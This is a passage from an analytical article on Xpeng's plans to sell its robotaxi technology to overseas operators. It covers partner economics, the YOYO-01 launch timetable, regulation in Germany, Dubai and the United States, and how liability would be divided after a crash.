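That 90,000 yuan comes out of the partner's earnings. In the estimate, an operator with one remote officer for every ten cars had 51 yuan a day left, and Xpeng's 10 percent would take 42 yuan of that. A partner in Guangzhou would hardly accept those terms, but one in a city with much higher fares might.

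Xpeng's services have far higher margins than its cars. 郭 reports a gross margin of 67.1 percent on "services and other" in the third quarter. But income from services can be irregular. 孙 (2026) explains in *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用* that Xpeng's overall margin fell by 1.8 percentage points that quarter, partly because a large payment for development work for Volkswagen had come in the previous quarter.

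It is still unclear how Xpeng and a partner would divide the work. Xpeng has not said who would employ the remote operators, store the video or pay if a software fault kept the cars off the road. The Guangzhou service doesn't test this arrangement because Xpeng holds the permit and takes the orders itself. Xpeng could test how complete its solution is by giving ten cars in Guangzhou to an outside operator and counting how often that operator had to ask for help.

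### YOYO-01 and the small owner

Xpeng wants to sell operators the YOYO-01, its first purpose-built robotaxi, which it plans to launch in 2027. He Xiaopeng announced the name and the year at Tech Day, but reports of the event give no price, seat count, range or sensors. They also don't specify whether the car has a steering wheel, which would affect its approval abroad and how staff move it after a breakdown.

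EconoTimes' *XPeng Targets 2027 Global Robotaxi Launch Amid Overseas Expansion* says YOYO-01 is already in Level 4 trials. This is probably a mix-up with the GX robotaxi, which 快科技 names as the main vehicle in Xpeng's tests so far. If YOYO-01's body, camera positions or brakes differ from the GX's, Xpeng will have to repeat many of those tests.

Xpeng says the car is for the 终端市场 ("end market"), which may include more than large taxi companies. He Xiaopeng suggested in his presentation that individuals and very small firms could earn money from robotaxis where the law allows. Xpeng had floated a similar idea a year earlier, in which small businesses in Chinese towns would each buy at least 30 cars, according to Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025).

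Thirty cars at 200,000 yuan each would cost 6 million yuan. At 51 yuan per car per day, the owner would earn about 558,000 yuan a year, or 9 percent of the purchase price. If Xpeng took a tenth of the fares, the owner's earnings would fall to about 99,000 yuan, or less than 2 percent, before interest on any loan. The owner would also need three remote officers on duty at all times.

Someone with a single car couldn't pay to have it supervised, cleaned and insured, so a larger company would have to do this. The owner would then be an investor who carries the risk of too few passengers. This arrangement would let Xpeng and its partners expand with owners' savings, which is a good reason for regulators to look closely at any promised returns.

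### Signed partners and talks

Xpeng has not named a foreign company that has agreed to run its robotaxis. Its two best-known partners have agreed to other things.

Alibaba's map app Amap, which is to take bookings for the robotaxi, became the robotaxi's first "ecosystem partner" in November 2025, according to TechNode's *Xpeng targets 2026 with three robotaxi models and mass produced humanoid robot* (2025). Inside China Auto calls Amap the first *global* ecosystem partner, but most of its users are in China, where it can bring Xpeng passengers. The announcement did not commit Amap to buying cars or running a fleet abroad.

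Volkswagen has a much deeper relationship with Xpeng. It bought 4.99 percent of the company for about $700 million in 2023, according to TechNode's *Xpeng plans to offer its technology stack to more overseas automakers* (2026). The two also develop car technology together, with Xpeng contributing software and driver assistance and Volkswagen contributing vehicle engineering and testing, according to TechNode's *XPENG opens vehicle platforms, chips and engineering tools to global partners* (2026). This is good evidence that a large foreign carmaker trusts Xpeng's engineering, but it is not a robotaxi order, and Volkswagen has its own robotaxi, the ID. Buzz AD.

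Xpeng's new technology business, XPENG AI Engineering, may expand this work. Vice-chairman Brian Gu leads it and expects revenue from 2027. If Xpeng reports higher technology income that year, the increase could come partly or entirely from chips and car platforms, so readers would need a separate figure to see how much robotaxis contributed.

The robotaxi talks are harder to assess. In July, He Xiaopeng spoke of dozens of potential partners, over half of them outside China. At the Paris motor show in October, he said Xpeng was talking to several leading European mobility platforms and expected to announce progress soon, 每经网 reported. Six weeks later, at Tech Day, Xpeng still spoke of discussions with several global platforms and did not name them.

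Large companies can easily take a year to agree on something this complicated, so the silence isn't a bad sign yet. But "in talks" can mean anything from one meeting to a contract awaiting signature. A firm order would specify the operator, the city, the number of cars and the delivery date. An agreement to "explore cooperation" would commit neither side to much.

### Four versions of the timetable

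Xpeng's leaders and the press have given several dates for the expansion abroad.

| Statement | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| He Xiaopeng, August | Expand with platforms in major Chinese and foreign cities | |
| Brian Gu, October | Trials abroad | Wider rollout in two to three years |
| Results call, November | Supply the complete solution to partners | Large-scale expansion from 2028, starting abroad |
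| EconoTimes, November | Worldwide launch of YOYO-01 | |

Gu's version, in CNA's *China's Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year* (2026), is the most useful because it separates a trial from a wider service. Two to three years from the interview is late 2028 to late 2029. The start of that period overlaps with the plan from the results call.

A "worldwide launch" in 2027 could mean that Xpeng unveils YOYO-01 and invites orders from any country, that it delivers a few cars for a foreign trial, or that passengers in several countries can order a ride. The first is the most likely because it depends only on Xpeng, and the third would contradict what Gu has said.

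Xpeng took a year to go from announcing its robotaxi plans to carrying passengers in the GX robotaxi with an empty driver's seat in Guangzhou. If it unveiled YOYO-01 in mid-2027 and kept up that pace in a foreign city, it would reach the same stage in mid-2028. That would be fast, since Xpeng would be working outside its home city.

郭 also reports a hope that operations will grow "exponentially" over the next three years. This describes how operations would grow but not how large they would become. A fleet of 100 cars that doubled every year would have only 800 after three years.

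### Driver assistance is a separate approval

Some of Xpeng's news from Europe concerns Level 2 systems, though it sounds like progress for the robotaxi. In June, He Xiaopeng welcomed a new version of UN Regulation 171, and the headline of Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng* (2026) says that autonomous driving can legally enter global markets by the end of the year. The regulation covers only driver assistance, so it does not allow Xpeng to operate cars with no one in the driver's seat.

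Xpeng hopes to deliver its driver assistance to European customers in the first half of 2027. This would help the robotaxi indirectly by giving the company recordings of European roads and experience with European regulators. The GX is also going on sale in the Middle East, where 黄 reports almost 4,000 orders before Xpeng announced a price. A robotaxi partner there could share workshops and spare parts with private GX owners.

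### Before the first ride in Germany or Dubai

Xpeng has not said where its first foreign trial will be. Germany and Dubai are useful examples because both have laws for driverless cars and both drive on the right, as mainland China does. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow Level 4 cars in approved areas, and added a detailed regulation in 2022. Dubai passed its law on autonomous vehicles in 2023, and its Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) is in charge of them.

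| Task | Germany | Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the car and its driving system | The car must meet import standards and pass the RTA's technical tests |
| Operating permit | The state authority approves the area, and the operator needs a passenger transport licence | The RTA licenses the operator and decides where the cars may drive |
| Local testing | A federal test permit, with continuous supervision | Trials under the RTA's conditions |
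| Data | EU data protection law covers people the cameras film, and the federal authority can demand driving data | The UAE's data protection law applies |
| Insurance | Liability cover has to include the remote supervisor | The operator has to insure the car |
| Remote staff | A qualified "technical supervisor" must be able to approve manoeuvres and switch off the system | The RTA can set conditions in the permit |

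Vehicle approval would probably take longest in Germany. China is not part of the UN agreement under which many countries accept one another's vehicle approvals, so Xpeng couldn't rely on its Guangzhou permit. It would have to supply a safety case, describe the conditions in which the car can drive and show that it is protected against cyberattacks. The EU also has its own approval route for fully automated cars. When adopted in 2022, its rules allowed only 1,500 cars of each type a year, enough for a trial but far too few for a large fleet.

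German law also addresses the kind of failure that stranded Baidu's passengers in Wuhan. A car that loses its connection must bring itself to a stop in the safest place it can. Xpeng would need to show that its car does this with the connection cut, including on a fast road. The technical supervisor may approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, but does not steer the car. Remote steering falls under a separate German regulation from 2025, so the rules that apply depend on whether Xpeng's "cloud takeover" means advising the car or driving it.

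Local testing has to cover driving habits and weather not found in Guangzhou. On many German residential streets, the car coming from the right goes first, even from a smaller road, and no sign marks this. In Dubai, testers would want to check what the cameras can detect in blowing sand and whether the computers still work after the car has been parked in the summer sun for hours.

The cameras on Xpeng's car record faces and number plates. EU law restricts sending such data to countries without equivalent protection, and letting someone in China view it remotely counts as sending it. Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, partly for allowing this kind of remote access. Xpeng could face the same problem if an engineer in Guangzhou opened a video of a near miss in Munich, so it would probably have to store and review most of its European video in Europe.

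Trade rules add to the price. 孙 reports that China will cut its tax rebate on exported electric cars from 13 to 9 percent in April 2027, a difference of about 8,000 yuan on a 200,000-yuan car. In 2024 the EU added a duty of 20.7 percent to Xpeng's Chinese-built electric cars, on top of the normal 10 percent. If both duties applied to the robotaxi, they would add about 61,000 yuan to a 200,000-yuan vehicle. Xpeng could avoid them by building the robotaxi in Austria, where the contract manufacturer Magna already assembles some Xpeng cars.

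Dubai looks simpler in one respect, because a single authority handles most of the decisions. But that authority can also choose which companies to admit, and by 2025 it had already signed agreements with Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide.

### Why the United States is closed

"Worldwide" almost certainly excludes the United States. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule banning the import and sale of cars whose software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The department cited the risk that a foreign government could use connected cars to collect data or interfere with traffic. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and covers automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. A ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030.

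An American taxi company couldn't avoid the US rule on connected cars by buying YOYO-01 and running the service itself, because the software would still be Xpeng's. Building the car in the United States wouldn't help either, because the rule separately bars manufacturers under Chinese control from selling new connected cars there. The Commerce Department can authorise exceptions, but a Chinese car that films American streets and drives itself is close to what the rule was written to prevent.

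### WeRide in Abu Dhabi

WeRide has already done much of what Xpeng plans to do abroad. It began offering robotaxi rides in Abu Dhabi in 2021 and joined Uber's app there in December 2024, with safety officers aboard. In November 2025 it started commercial rides with no employee in the car. By its own count, it had more than 100 robotaxis in the city at that time, and the fleet has probably grown since. A local company, Tawasul, looks after the cars.

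WeRide has named partners, paying passengers and a permit for driverless cars. Its robotaxis brought in at least 90 million yuan outside China in the third quarter of 2026, judging by its total and the share it earned abroad. Xpeng has no comparable robotaxi service abroad.

WeRide's dates are also a check on Xpeng's timetable. WeRide took four years to go from its first public rides in Abu Dhabi to commercial rides without an employee on board, though only 11 months of that came after it joined Uber. If Xpeng began a trial in mid-2027 and also needed 11 months, it could remove the safety officer in mid-2028. Xpeng would be dealing with a regulator that now knows what to ask for, but WeRide had already driven on the same streets for three years before its 11 months began.

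Pony.ai is also moving into Europe. In October it began testing its newest robotaxi in Manchester, its second British city, according to a headline in Gasgoo's *XPENG Presents XPENG AI ENGINEERING, Opens Smart Vehicle and Physical AI Partnerships* (2026). Some of the platforms Xpeng wants to supply may already have a supplier by the time it has a car to deliver.

### Less capital, divided responsibility

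Xpeng would save money by leaving the fleets to partners. A fleet of 50,000 cars, the upper end of what Pony.ai says it needs, would cost 10 billion yuan at 200,000 yuan each. That is 22 percent of Xpeng's 45.4 billion yuan in cash reserves, and the company is still making a loss. A local partner may also have garages, customers and a working relationship with the city. But the partner bears the loss if the cars stand empty, so it will probably ask for a low price or a guarantee.

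The arrangement's weakness would appear after a crash. Suppose a robotaxi in Munich hits a cyclist at dusk because dirt has covered part of a camera. The partner's crew should have found the dirt during the morning check. Xpeng's software should have detected the blocked view and slowed the car, and the remote supervisor had dismissed a warning an hour before the crash.

Under German law, the cyclist can claim from the partner, as the car's keeper, and from its insurer without proving that anyone was careless. The insurer may then try to recover the money from Xpeng. New EU rules on product liability, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer. A partner that imported the cars itself could therefore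 be liable for faults in Xpeng's software as well as in its own cleaning.

Dubai's law likewise makes the operator compensate the victim first and then pursue whoever caused the crash. This spares the cyclist from having to work out which company was at fault, but it leaves the partner in a weak position if Xpeng holds the records and is the only company that can interpret them. A careful partner would insist on its own copy of the driving data and on an outside expert to examine it.

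Divided responsibility can also delay the decision to suspend service. A partner loses fares while its cars are parked, and Xpeng may be reluctant to admit that a fault in one city affects all the others. Since every fleet would depend on Xpeng's software, a bad update could disable cars in Munich and Dubai on the same night. The contract should let either company take the cars off the road without the other's consent, and require Xpeng to warn every partner as soon as one of them reports a dangerous fault.
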